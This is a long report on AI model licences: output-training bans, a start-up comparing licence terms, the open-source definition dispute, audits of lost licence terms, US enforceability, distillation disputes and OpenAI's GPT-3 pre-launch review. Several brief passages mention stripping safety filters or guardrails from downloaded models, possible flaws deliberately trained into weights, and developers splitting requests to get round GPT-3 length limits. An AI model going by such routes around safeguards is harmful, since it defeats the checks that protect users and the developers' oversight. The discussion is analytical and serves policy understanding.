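A firm can train one model on another's outputs, which is often much cheaper than having people write or draw the examples. Several developers forbid this, some more broadly than others. Black Forest Labs forbids using FLUX pictures to train a model that competes with FLUX. Stability AI forbids using its models or their outputs to create or improve any foundational generative model except Stability AI's own models and versions of them. Tencent's ban covers every AI model outside the Hunyuan family, so read literally, it stops a firm from using HunyuanImage pictures to train a filter that detects fakes.

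Meta's Llama 2 licence forbade using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The Llama 4 licence allows this, but a developer that distributes the resulting model must give it a name beginning with "Llama". TechTarget's *A legal minefield*, a June 2026 guide for businesses, still describes Llama as prohibiting the training of competing models. A developer that relied on the guide would forgo a use that Llama 4's licence allows. Kimi K3's licence has no such ban.

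A ban on using a model's outputs to train competing models makes it harder for a downstream developer to stop using that model. If the ban is enforceable, which is uncertain, a firm that pays for FLUX dev can't use the pictures it generates to train a competing replacement and then stop paying.

### A start-up with an image editor and a writing assistant

Suppose a start-up has its headquarters in New York, a small sales office in Dublin, $2 million in annual revenue and customers across Europe. It wants to fine-tune models and sell an image editor and a writing assistant. Some recent models have licences with no conditions on a company's size or location. Tencent (2026) released its Hy3 language model under Apache 2.0 on 6 July 2026, for developers worldwide. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for use on a firm's own machines, on the same terms on 10 August (Hugging Face, *Meta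 is back with Muse Glimmer*, 2026).

The last column of the table assumes that the buyer had a billion monthly users throughout 2025 and sells access to AI models through a cloud business. The buyer purchases the start-up's shares, so the start-up continues as a subsidiary.

| Model | May the start-up use it? | Main terms | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Image editor** | | | |
| FLUX.2 klein 4B | Yes | Apache 2.0 | No change |
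| FLUX.2 dev | With a paid licence | Fees, usage reports, filters or human review | The start-up can't transfer its licence to the buyer |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Yes | Eleven forbidden uses, which customers must also accept | No change |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Only with an enterprise licence, because revenue exceeds $1 million | Whatever Stability AI agrees to | Still needs an enterprise licence |
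| HunyuanImage 3.0 | Not for its European customers | No use or display of outputs in the EU, UK or South Korea | Exclusion remains; the buyer needs Tencent's permission to use the model itself |
| **Writing assistant** | | | |
| Llama 4 | Yes | "Built with Llama", acceptable use policy, indemnity for Meta | The start-up probably keeps its licence; the buyer needs Meta's permission to use the model itself |
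| Kimi K3 | Yes | Keep the copyright notice; no display duty at this size | Needs an agreement with Moonshot, unless it uses a certified partner |
| Hy3 or Muse Glimmer | Yes | Apache 2.0 | No change |

The start-up could build both products without asking anyone for permission, for example with FLUX.2 klein 4B and Hy3. If FLUX.2 dev made noticeably better edits, the start-up would have to decide whether they were worth the fees and usage reports.

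The start-up's rights under the Llama 4 licence depend on where it has its main office. If it moved its headquarters to Dublin, it would lose the right to build on the multimodal models, even if its customers stayed the same.

The effect of the purchase is clearest for Kimi K3. The condition covers any licensee whose affiliates sell access to models and whose group revenue passes $20 million, so the start-up would fall under it as soon as it joined the group, even if its writing assistant still had only a few thousand users. Since K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes, a company this small would probably pay a provider to run the model, and the condition wouldn't apply if that provider were a certified partner.

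The Llama 4 clause is harder to interpret. It counts the users of a licensee's affiliates on the release date, when the buyer and the start-up had no connection, so the start-up's licence should survive the acquisition. Meta might object that the buyer had acquired a model it couldn't have licensed directly. The case for continued use would be weaker if the buyer closed the start-up and took over its product, because the licence is non-transferable and the buyer would need its own. A founder who hopes to sell the company therefore has a good reason to prefer a model under Apache 2.0 from the start, even if a restricted model is free today.

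### The dispute over "open source"

Developers sometimes describe models with these conditions as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objects to this. Its ten criteria for software licences, which Mozilla lists, include bans on discrimination against persons or groups and against "fields of endeavor". A licence that allows only non-commercial use fails to meet the definition because business is a field of endeavour, and a RAIL fails because it rules out uses such as medical advice.

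The Open Source Initiative completed a separate Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. Its article *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) bases its case on the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system without asking the rights holder for permission. A developer must publish the weights and the training code, together with either the training data or a detailed account of how it built the data. With only the weights, a user can change how a model behaves but can't fully investigate why. The article's example is Olmo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new information into Olmo's training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They could do this only because Ai2 had published the full training set and intermediate versions of the model.

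The case against banning any field of use is largely about permission. Open source software became so widely used partly because programmers can combine hundreds of components without negotiating with their authors. If each component had its own list of forbidden uses, a lawyer would have to compare the lists before programmers could combine them. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom model licences create legal risk because they are unfamiliar and their restrictions are hard to interpret. Use restrictions also let a private company decide which lawful activities other people may pursue. Someone who trusts Stability AI to ban only harmful uses may not trust Baidu's ban on content "subverting state power", yet both bans rest on the same principle. On this view, legislatures and courts should decide what people may do with a general tool, because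 legislatures answer to voters and courts have to give reasons.

Supporters of RAILs can reply that an original developer already makes a moral choice when it lets everyone use a model. Suppose a research group knows that its image generator could help an immigration office judge whether asylum seekers are lying, and that no local statute forbids this. If the group could only use an open source licence, it would have to permit that use or keep the model to itself. A RAIL lets it share the model with nearly everyone and refuse this one use. The developers whom McDuff and colleagues interviewed were in a similar position. If such a group would otherwise publish nothing, the restricted licence gives the public more freedom. Legislation is also slow and differs between countries, whereas a licence can apply on the day of release wherever people download the model. Most RAIL clauses forbid conduct,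 such as harassment, and leave the same person free to use the model for everything else.

Part of this dispute is only about the term "open source". A developer that wants restrictions can call its model "open weight" instead, as Willison notes Moonshot consistently does with K3. But the "open source" label has commercial value and, in the EU, some legal significance, so developers have a reason to apply it too broadly. In *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, a user complained that Stability AI professed "core open source principles" while limiting free commercial use to firms below its revenue ceiling.

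The substantive disagreement is about whether use restrictions prevent enough harm to justify the trouble they cause honest users. The Open Source Initiative has a much better argument if a licensor never enforces the restrictions, but the RAIL position becomes much stronger if they let a licensor stop even a few serious abuses that the law permits.

Removing the restrictions doesn't make a model open source under the AI definition. TechTarget reports that Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and found that none of the 40 with available weights qualified. In August, Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the data information the definition requires. Saini (2026) reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* that Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, considers Muse Glimmer's licence truly open source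 but says the model isn't fully open source because Meta released only the weights. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that developers often can't legally share their training data, so a strict definition would rule out open distribution.

### Which models builders choose

Downstream developers seem to choose models mainly on quality and cost, and to use the licence to decide between models that are otherwise close. Cursor's comparison of base models for Composer 2, for example, covered coding ability and running costs. In Mozilla's September 2026 edition, the best open-weight model is three points behind the leading closed model on a general index of model ability, at 60% of the price.

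Some original developers evidently believe that restrictive terms cost them users. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that geographical restrictions had hindered adoption of the Hy3 preview, and Tencent dropped them for the full release. Saini describes Meta's use of Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer as part of an attempt to win back developers from Chinese rivals such as Kimi K3. But a strong enough model can still attract hosting companies, as K3 did under stricter terms than its predecessor's.

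The popularity of Chinese models has alarmed some American politicians. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on their use by US firms, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that start-ups and large companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. These examples do not show how much of the companies' business depends on Chinese models.

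The chairmen consider this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative. A firm that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its customers' data to China, which addresses one common worry. But it could still depend on a Chinese company for future versions, and it may be unable to detect a flaw deliberately trained into the weights.

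Many technology companies oppose broader limits. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter defending open-weight models after the Trump administration had considered restricting them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter was published, but Anthropic did not. According to Mozilla, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it by September. The chairmen's narrower proposal would still affect the New York start-up. Apache 2.0 lets it sell a writing assistant built on Hy3 to anyone, but the proposal would require it to replace the model before using the assistant in government contract work.

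## Whether restrictions survive reuse and can be enforced

The New York start-up compared licences before choosing a model. Many developers skip this step or leave a model's conditions out of what they publish. Three audits led by researchers at Queen's University in Canada found that the conditions rarely reach finished software. The licensor may then need a court to enforce them, but it is doubtful that a court would help, at least in the United States.

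### How terms get lost on the way to an application

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) followed the licences of Hugging Face models into projects on GitHub, where programmers publish source code. They collected information on 1,627,519 models but traced only the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name, then analysed the code to check that it loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models used in 136,375 projects. Finally, they ran a licence scanner on each project's licence and notice files.

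The researchers checked whether each project's licence was compatible with the model's, using a standard compatibility table for software licences that they extended with rules for AI licences. They knew both licences for 362,424 links between a model and a project. The licences conflicted in 128,568 of these (35.5%), nearly always because a project with a permissive licence used a model with stricter terms. Projects kept AI-specific licences, such as RAILs and Meta's Llama licences, in only 0.4% of cases.

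An MIT label on a project doesn't prove that its author broke the model's licence, because programmers can publish their own code under MIT and still use a model on other terms. Jewitt and colleagues note that AI licences commonly allow this if the project includes the model's original terms. Many projects may not even have to include them. The search looked for code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Stable Diffusion's flow-down clause, for example, covers distributing the model or offering it as a service, and someone who publishes only code that names the model arguably does neither.

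The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on the table used to decide which licences are compatible. Only 3.2% of the links conflict under a European Union table that has no rules for AI licences. In the researchers' own results, 84.9% of the conflicts were between an AI licence on the model and a permissive licence on the project. If those were not counted, the rate would be about 5%.

The 0.4% figure is better evidence, but for the more modest conclusion that people who read a typical project's files learn nothing about what the model's licence forbids, whether or not the author has breached it. The scanner could detect several licences in one project, so it should have counted a project with MIT-licensed code and a copy of the model's licence as keeping the terms, but it counted hardly any projects that way.

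The later study *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains, each running from a training dataset to a model and then to an application. AI licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. This doesn't necessarily mean that developers had become more careful since the first audit, because the later study covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and counts a model once for each of its training datasets. One of the models, StarCoder, writes computer code and has a licence with use restrictions. Of the 321 applications that used it and had a recognisable licence, 314 dropped StarCoder's licence.

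Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while no other type reached 7%. This is weak evidence that developers take care to preserve permissive licences. Most GitHub projects have one anyway, so a programmer who chose MIT out of habit would usually match a permissive model licence by accident.

Relabelling can also make material appear to carry permissions that nobody gave. Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with an MIT licence label although the rights holders had granted no such licence. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one dataset, model or application had no declared licence, and the next developer often assigned a specific one.

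Developers also neglect the main condition of permissive licences, which is to pass on the licence text and any copyright notices. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models with permissive labels and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications. The researchers suggest that much of the gap is due to site design, since GitHub users expect a separate licence file in a project, whereas on Hugging Face the licence is mainly an entry on the model's description page. Large organisations did no better, with both documents present for only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed verified organisations on Hugging Face.

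The researchers then checked whether applications that used the few models with complete documents included those models' copyright notices. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%), though an application that only loads a model by name may not have to include it.

Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text, users may lack clear permission to use the model. The risk seems small when the original developer chose the label, because a company that advertised its model as MIT-licensed would struggle to convince a court that people were wrong to believe it. The risk is greater when someone else uploaded a copy and chose a label they had no right to give.

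### Proposals for tracking licences

In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt and colleagues propose that Hugging Face and GitHub display the licences of a model's sources next to its own and warn users when the licences conflict. They also want tools that automatically produce an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the datasets and models in a product. Two existing standards, SPDX and CycloneDX, can represent such a list, but the researchers know of no tool that fills it in. Model publishers could start now by naming their training datasets, since Hugging Face already provides a field for this.

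Chae and colleagues also want developers to disclose other influences on a model, such as an earlier model whose outputs they used for training. The new model may have learned when to refuse requests from the earlier one, and a downstream developer can't tell that from a list of datasets.

The 2025 audit included a prototype, LicenseRec, that recommends a licence compatible with everything a project uses. It found at least one such licence for 86.4% of the licence conflicts between models and projects. This figure measures how often a compatible licence exists, and a developer could adopt the recommended one without any change in how people use the project.

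Tracking would mainly help companies that want to comply, and would make it harder for others to plead ignorance. It can't do much about people who delete the record on purpose, so the researchers advise rights holders who need compliance to use contracts or gated access as well as a licence label.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that US courts may well refuse to enforce many of these terms. They start with copyright because a software licence normally permits something that copyright would otherwise forbid. A licensor can attach conditions to that permission and sue for infringement if someone breaks them. Because copyright doesn't depend on agreement, the licensor can also sue people who never saw the licence.

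Courts in the US and Europe have enforced open-source software licences. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US federal appeals court held that the terms of an open-source licence were enforceable copyright conditions. In 2023 a court in Milan held that a company had lost its permission by breaching an open-source licence, so its commercial distribution infringed copyright. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for violations of the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified software to share their source code.

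These cases give licensors of AI models only limited support, because they concerned software that people had written, and the breaches that courts in Milan and Paris punished were closely connected with distributing it. US courts separate conditions, which limit the permission itself, from promises, which a licensor can enforce only under contract law. A condition has to be connected to the rights that copyright gives, such as control over copying. A rule about which notices must accompany each copy probably passes this test. A ban on giving medical advice might fail it even if the weights were protected by copyright, because giving advice isn't copying.

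Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights. US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office compares a person who writes a prompt for an image generator to someone who gives instructions to a commissioned artist, and it generally refuses to register the resulting picture because the machine determined the details. A model's developers similarly choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably just a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

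Copyright protects compiled computer programs, although they too are long series of numbers that no one can read. Henderson and Lemley distinguish them from model weights because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. This distinction works well for a model trained on text collected from the internet. It is less decisive if a company's staff wrote the training examples and the model memorised them, since the company could then say that the weights contain copies of its own work. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a developer would say this in court. Authors suing AI companies make the same claim about their books, and the companies have been denying it.

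A developer probably has copyright in the software that comes with a model. But users can run the weights with other software, so that copyright gives the developer little control.

Chae and colleagues agree that copyright in weights is unlikely, though they note there is no settled precedent. Legal scholars have raised similar doubts about weights under Canadian and EU law. If these doubts are right, a RAIL on a set of weights lacks the copyright basis that made open-source licences enforceable against third parties, and the licensor has to rely on contract.

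### Whether the user agreed

A contract can bind a user even if the licensor owns nothing, but only if the user agreed to it. US courts generally enforce clickwrap, which is terms that people accept by clicking a button. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, does not enforce browsewrap, where a site posts terms and declares that visitors have accepted them. Its rulings on cases in between, such as a notice beside a sign-in button, are less predictable.

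Someone who downloads Llama from Meta's official page has to click to accept the licence, so Meta can probably show that they agreed to it. But Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly upload copies of models with the terms changed or missing. The rule that using Llama 4 counts as acceptance would be hard to enforce against someone who found an unlabelled copy and had no reason to know what it was.

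In 2024 Meta lost a similar contract claim against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts from Facebook and Instagram. A federal court in California rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the posts without logging in, and so without using an account subject to Meta's terms.

### When copyright law displaces a contract

Even a knowingly accepted contract can be unenforceable in the United States because of pre-emption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. State law governs contracts, and the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Courts have applied this rule even to material that copyright doesn't protect, such as facts. A developer that can't claim copyright in its weights may therefore be unable to create much the same right by contract.

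Copyright law usually doesn't displace a contract claim that depends on some extra element making it different in kind from a claim about copying. Federal appeals courts disagree about what extra element is enough. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a ban on commercial use of a database, reasoning that a contract binds only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. On that view, copyright law almost never displaces a contract.

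The Second Circuit, in New York, took a stricter view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. It accused Google of copying the transcriptions in breach of the site's terms, but it didn't own the copyright in the lyrics. The court rejected the claim because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs.

A federal judge in California, William Alsup, went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling public posts that belonged to X's users. Alsup held that a contract can be unenforceable if it obstructs the purposes of copyright law, even where the Copyright Act doesn't expressly override it. He distinguished a deal between two sophisticated companies from the standard terms that X imposed on hundreds of millions of people. The licence of a popular model is much closer to those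 standard terms.

The disagreement matters for Llama and the older Gemma models, whose licence disputes go to courts in California. Henderson and Lemley say the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" rejects the *ProCD* approach, so Meta and Google cannot be sure which rule would apply.

Bans on using outputs to train a rival model are the restrictions least likely to survive, because they resemble Genius's failed attempt to use its website terms to stop Google from copying lyrics whose copyright Genius did not own. Developers often tell users that users own the outputs, which makes it awkward to claim control over those outputs later. Many developers also defend their own training on other people's work as fair use, an exception to copyright, while trying to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs.

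Non-commercial terms have a better chance of being enforced. Courts usually accept that a promise to pay goes beyond copyright, and a licensor can present its free licence as part of an offer to sell a commercial one. Black Forest Labs' paid licence for FLUX should be more enforceable than its free one, because the customer has promised to pay.

Restrictions aimed at harm are the most likely of the three to be enforceable. A ban on impersonating real people protects their privacy and reputation, which copyright law doesn't deal with, and Alsup accepted that privacy laws could stand alongside copyright. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that has no account but uses ChatGPT to write disinformation in reply to social media posts. OpenAI could argue that it objects to the deception and the damage to its business, and that the copying is incidental. The claim might still fail if a court saw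 the terms as a private copyright system.

Developers thus have the least commercial reason to enforce the terms for which they have the best legal case. A company has an obvious motive to sue a rival that trained a model on its outputs and took its customers, but it gains much less by suing a stranger who used its free model to harass someone.

### People who received the model from someone else

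Contracts generally bind only the people who make them. This is a serious problem for open-weight licences, which are meant to let people share the model. Copyright solves this problem for ordinary open-source software, because each new recipient needs permission to copy the program and can get it only on the licence's terms. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the recipient needs no permission and can ignore the licence.

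The same is true of outputs. A ChatGPT user can post a thousand answers online, and a company that finds them can train a model on them without dealing with OpenAI. OpenAI might have a claim against the user if the user and the company had planned this together. Otherwise the user has probably done nothing wrong, because AI companies generally let people share outputs.

Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could treat the removal of a model's safeguards as hacking. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't break the federal computer-crime law merely by misusing something they were entitled to access. Someone who strips the safety filter from a downloaded image generator already has the whole file, so it is hard to argue that they broke into anything. The law against breaking digital locks is also unlikely to help the developer, because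 the Copyright Office has said that bypassing a model's guardrails doesn't violate it.

### The record of enforcement

Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had tried to enforce its terms by seeking damages or a court order. Apart from account suspensions, the closest example they found was Meta's attempt in 2023 to remove unofficial copies of its first Llama model from the internet. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted the copies, but gave up as the model spread and recipients began to contest the notices. The notices relied on copyright, so if the dispute had gone to court, a judge could have ruled that Meta had no copyright in the model.

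The risk of being sued in turn explains this record better than cost does, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms may have forbidden it, and a ruling that online terms are binding could help the owners of those websites sue them. The same risk may be deterring Google. Several companies have reportedly collected YouTube videos in breach of the site's terms, but Google had taken no legal action when Henderson and Lemley wrote.

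The most prominent recent dispute is about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of breaking its terms of service. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleged they had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic also said the practice undermined US export controls, and called for "rapid, coordinated action" by companies and policymakers (Fortune, 2026).

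Copyright would probably be of little use to Anthropic. *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) asks whether distillation is theft or merely learning if no one has copyright in a model's outputs. *License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, imagines Anthropic suing a distiller and adds breach of contract and various torts to the possible claims. If Anthropic's account is right, it could at least show that the developers opened accounts by deceiving it, which gives it a stronger case than a licensor whose model the defendant got from a third party. Even so, the claim would apply only to the account holders, because a company that downloads one of Moonshot's Kimi models doesn't agree to Anthropic's terms by doing so.

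Companies do sue over restrictions on AI when they have a signed contract and can accuse a competitor of breaking it. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its database to Alexi, another legal research company, in 2021. LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) reports that Fastcase sued in a federal court in Washington on 26 November 2025, alleging that Alexi had used the data to build a competing product. Alexi's chief executive denies any wrongdoing. Fastcase wants remedies that include the destruction of model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*.

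The Fastcase licence covers data, so the case won't decide whether anyone owns a model. Unlike most licensors of downloadable models, Fastcase also knows who signed its licence and can point to a rival product as the source of its loss.

### What terms do without a lawsuit

Untested terms can still deter a company, because a lawsuit would be expensive even if the company won. Henderson and Lemley also cite research by the law professor Tess Wilkinson-Ryan, who found that people feel they should keep to a contract even when the law wouldn't enforce it. Machine-learning researchers seem to take licence terms seriously, and some have described training on another company's outputs as "stealing".

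The terms can also discourage useful research. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 bans removing safety measures and makes no exception for researchers. A university team testing how easily those measures can be removed would have to break the policy, which might worry the university's lawyers. Midjourney, which runs a hosted image generator, once warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed copyright and cost it money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You". Researchers who were testing whether image models reproduce copyrighted pictures complained that the clause discouraged such work, and Midjourney later removed it.

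A licensor that sued over a RAIL and lost would weaken the deterrent for every other licensor too, which is another reason to expect few test cases.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to ban harmful uses, and they advise policymakers not to rely on developers' promises to enforce their own licences. They accept that the US Constitution's protection of free speech prevents the government from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could forbid. They would therefore like courts to enforce some narrow restrictions on harmful use while striking down bans on competition.

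### A language model that changes hands twice

Suppose a research group in California releases a language model under Stable Diffusion's licence, which forbids using the model to interpret medical results. A consultant clicks to accept the licence, fine-tunes the model on medical textbooks and uploads the new version to a model host, labelled MIT and without the restrictions. A software company finds it there, runs it on its own servers and sells access to clinics, one of which uses it to interpret blood tests. Assume this is legal where the clinic operates, so the original licence is the only rule against it.

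| Claim | In contract | In copyright, if the weights are protected |
|---|---|---|
| Research group against consultant | Strong, unless pre-empted | Strong |
| Research group against software company | Weak; the company never accepted the licence | Fairly strong |
| Research group against clinic | Weak; the clinic never accepted the licence | Weak; the clinic never copied the weights |
| Software company against consultant | Weak; the MIT licence excludes warranties | None |
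| Clinic against software company | Depends on their contract | None |

The research group's best claim is against the consultant, who agreed to pass on the restrictions but didn't. The group wouldn't have to prove that anyone had used the model for medicine. The consultant could answer that a rule about what must accompany each copy is a rule about copying, so copyright law displaces it. This defence would probably work better in New York courts than in Chicago courts. The duty to pass on the restrictions may therefore be easier to attack in a contract case than the restrictions themselves.

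Winning a lawsuit might not achieve much for the group. It gave the model away, so it would find it hard to prove a financial loss. It could ask the court to order the consultant to correct the label or take the listing down, but the software company would still have its copy.

The claim against the software company depends almost entirely on copyright. If the weights are protected, the consultant had no power to offer them under MIT, and the company's honest belief in the label wouldn't by itself excuse the copying. The company could rely on the group's original licence, which is open to everyone, but it would then have to accept the medical ban and impose it on its customers. If the weights aren't protected, the company can keep using them. A warning on the model host that the fine-tuned version came from a restricted model might have led a careful company to choose a different model.

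The clinic is the only party that has done what the licence was written to prevent, and it is the hardest one for the group to enforce the licence against. It sent text to a service and received text back. Its only contract is with the software company, whose terms contain nothing about medical results.

Suppose the consultant had kept the restrictions and the software company had put them in its contract with the clinic. The company could sue the clinic for breach, but it would be suing a customer over the use it was selling. The research group might argue that it should be able to enforce the clause itself because the clause was there for its benefit. US law sometimes allows this, but the group would have to find out about the clinic and then show that the company and the clinic had intended the group to have that right.

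## Reviewing a proposed product before it launches

The research group in the last example couldn't enforce its licence against a clinic it had never heard of. The provider of a hosted model can avoid that problem by requiring firms to describe their products before launch and rejecting any that look dangerous. OpenAI began doing this for products built on GPT-3 in 2020 and stopped within three years. By 2026 AI companies were again vetting some customers, mainly those who wanted powerful models with fewer safeguards for work in cybersecurity or biology.

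### How OpenAI reviewed products built on GPT-3

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an API partly because this made it easier to respond to misuse. The income would also help pay for its research, and most small firms couldn't have run such a large model themselves.

Developers with access could experiment freely but needed approval before an application went live. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a handbook for developers, OpenAI counted an application as live once it served more than five people, including the developer's own colleagues. A developer who launched without approval could lose access immediately, and perhaps permanently.

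Reviewers considered whether OpenAI supported the proposed type of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

OpenAI considered open-ended applications especially prone to misuse. Suppose a hotel has two writing tools that run on the same model. One drafts replies to guests' reviews, and a manager edits each draft before posting it. The other lets staff request any text they like, so someone could use it to write hundreds of fake reviews of a rival hotel. OpenAI preferred products with constraints, such as a person who checks the outputs, a content filter, a length limit or a restriction to one topic. Shevlane points out that an application without such constraints could act as a mere wrapper around GPT-3 and give its users all the access that OpenAI's controls were meant to limit.

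Applicants set out these details on OpenAI's pre-launch review form. They had to submit a video, at most two minutes long per feature, showing how the application handled several inputs, including at least one that was irrelevant or inappropriate. The maker of the hotel tool might have typed in a threat to a guest to show that the tool wouldn't polish it. Applicants also gave the maximum length of inputs and outputs, with outputs measured in tokens (the words and parts of words that a language model processes). They described their users and their measures against risk, such as filters, human checks and monitoring. OpenAI usually replied within two business days with an approval, a request for more information or, in some cases, a rejection.

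Most of this evidence came from the applicant, who also chose which inappropriate input to show. The review was therefore better at finding careless developers than dishonest ones. One OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the company could extend its control by assuming developers were "well-intentioned but lazy" and giving them safety tools that were easier to adopt than to build. Reviewers could also ask for changes, such as requiring users to log in. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?* (jkane), a staff member said that the review was mainly for safety and that the company tried to give refused applicants enough feedback to amend their products.

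The guidelines behind the review were much more detailed than OpenAI's earlier discussions of GPT-2, which had centred on fake text spreading across the internet. The guidelines treated medical diagnosis, search-engine optimisation and the sorting of tweets by political sentiment as risky. Shevlane thinks this is because a company pays more attention to the risks it can do something about. Whether to publish GPT-2 was a single decision that covered every possible use, but with an API OpenAI could allow one product and refuse another. He accepts that the guidelines may also have been more detailed because GPT-3 was more capable and OpenAI had had longer to think about language models.

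Even detailed rules left developers unsure what was allowed. *Confused with the use case guideline*, another forum thread, quotes a rule that OpenAI sometimes approved summarising tools if they accepted no more than 150 tokens, about a paragraph, and used its content filter. The developer who started the thread asked whether the limit applied to each request or to everything a user entered, and concluded that a product might be allowed to split a 600-token text into four requests. In jkane's thread, someone asked whether a user could upload a long document as a file and then ask the model questions whose answers amounted to a summary. Either method would have defeated the purpose of the limit, but an honest developer could have believed that it complied.

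### How the review ended

OpenAI removed the review in stages. In November 2021, it ended the waiting list, so developers in supported countries could start experimenting immediately, but they still needed approval to launch (OpenAI, 2021). Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice-president, said in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) that the rate of misuse the company had identified was "really, really low". That rate excludes any misuse that OpenAI did not detect.

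OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published the following March, gives more detail. The company had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. That could still be a low rate of misuse, because tens of thousands of developers had used the API. But the misuse differed from the political influence campaigns that OpenAI had mainly prepared for. Because people running earlier campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand, the company had capped the length of outputs. In a pilot study of longer outputs, it found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater danger. It also kept finding problems that had featured less in its risk assessments, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

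These findings weaken the case for the review in its original form. Applicants had been reporting a maximum output length, which turned out to matter little. Reviewers would also find it hard to foresee role-play from an application form, since a developer can describe a storytelling product accurately without knowing what stories users will want.

The next change came on 25 October 2022, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). Developers still had to submit applications, but they could launch without waiting for a reply if they followed the rules. The new form required a description of about two sentences and a short screen recording, which no longer had to include an inappropriate input. Developers also had to confirm that they were sending OpenAI an identifier for each end user.

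Developers saw advantages and disadvantages in pre-launch review. In the forum thread *New Open AI App Review Process*, one recalled long delays under the old system, although OpenAI had described a two-day reply as typical. Another worried about spending months on a product, launching it and then discovering that they had misunderstood the rules. An early refusal can save an honest firm much of that wasted work.

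Registration lasted only two more weeks, until 9 November 2022 according to the changelog. OpenAI didn't publicise the removal of the review widely until 1 March 2023, when its *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* listed it among changes from the previous six months. TechCrunch's *Addressing criticism, OpenAI will no longer use customer data* reported it that day as a new policy, so March 2023 can look like the end date.

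OpenAI mainly argued that it could now monitor products after launch. In a notice to developers, quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, it predicted that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause less friction. A spokesperson also told TechCrunch that "the overwhelming majority of apps were approved during the vetting process". TechCrunch suggested a commercial motive too, since OpenAI could accept more customers without a queue and was under pressure to make money after Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that one of the company's biggest concerns was how to become "super friendly to developers".

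The March announcement also shows that OpenAI had become much more accepting of open-ended products. The first customer it presented was Snapchat, whose customisable chatbot, My AI, could recommend things or write a haiku for a friend. In 2020, such a product would have raised most of the reviewers' concerns about open-endedness.

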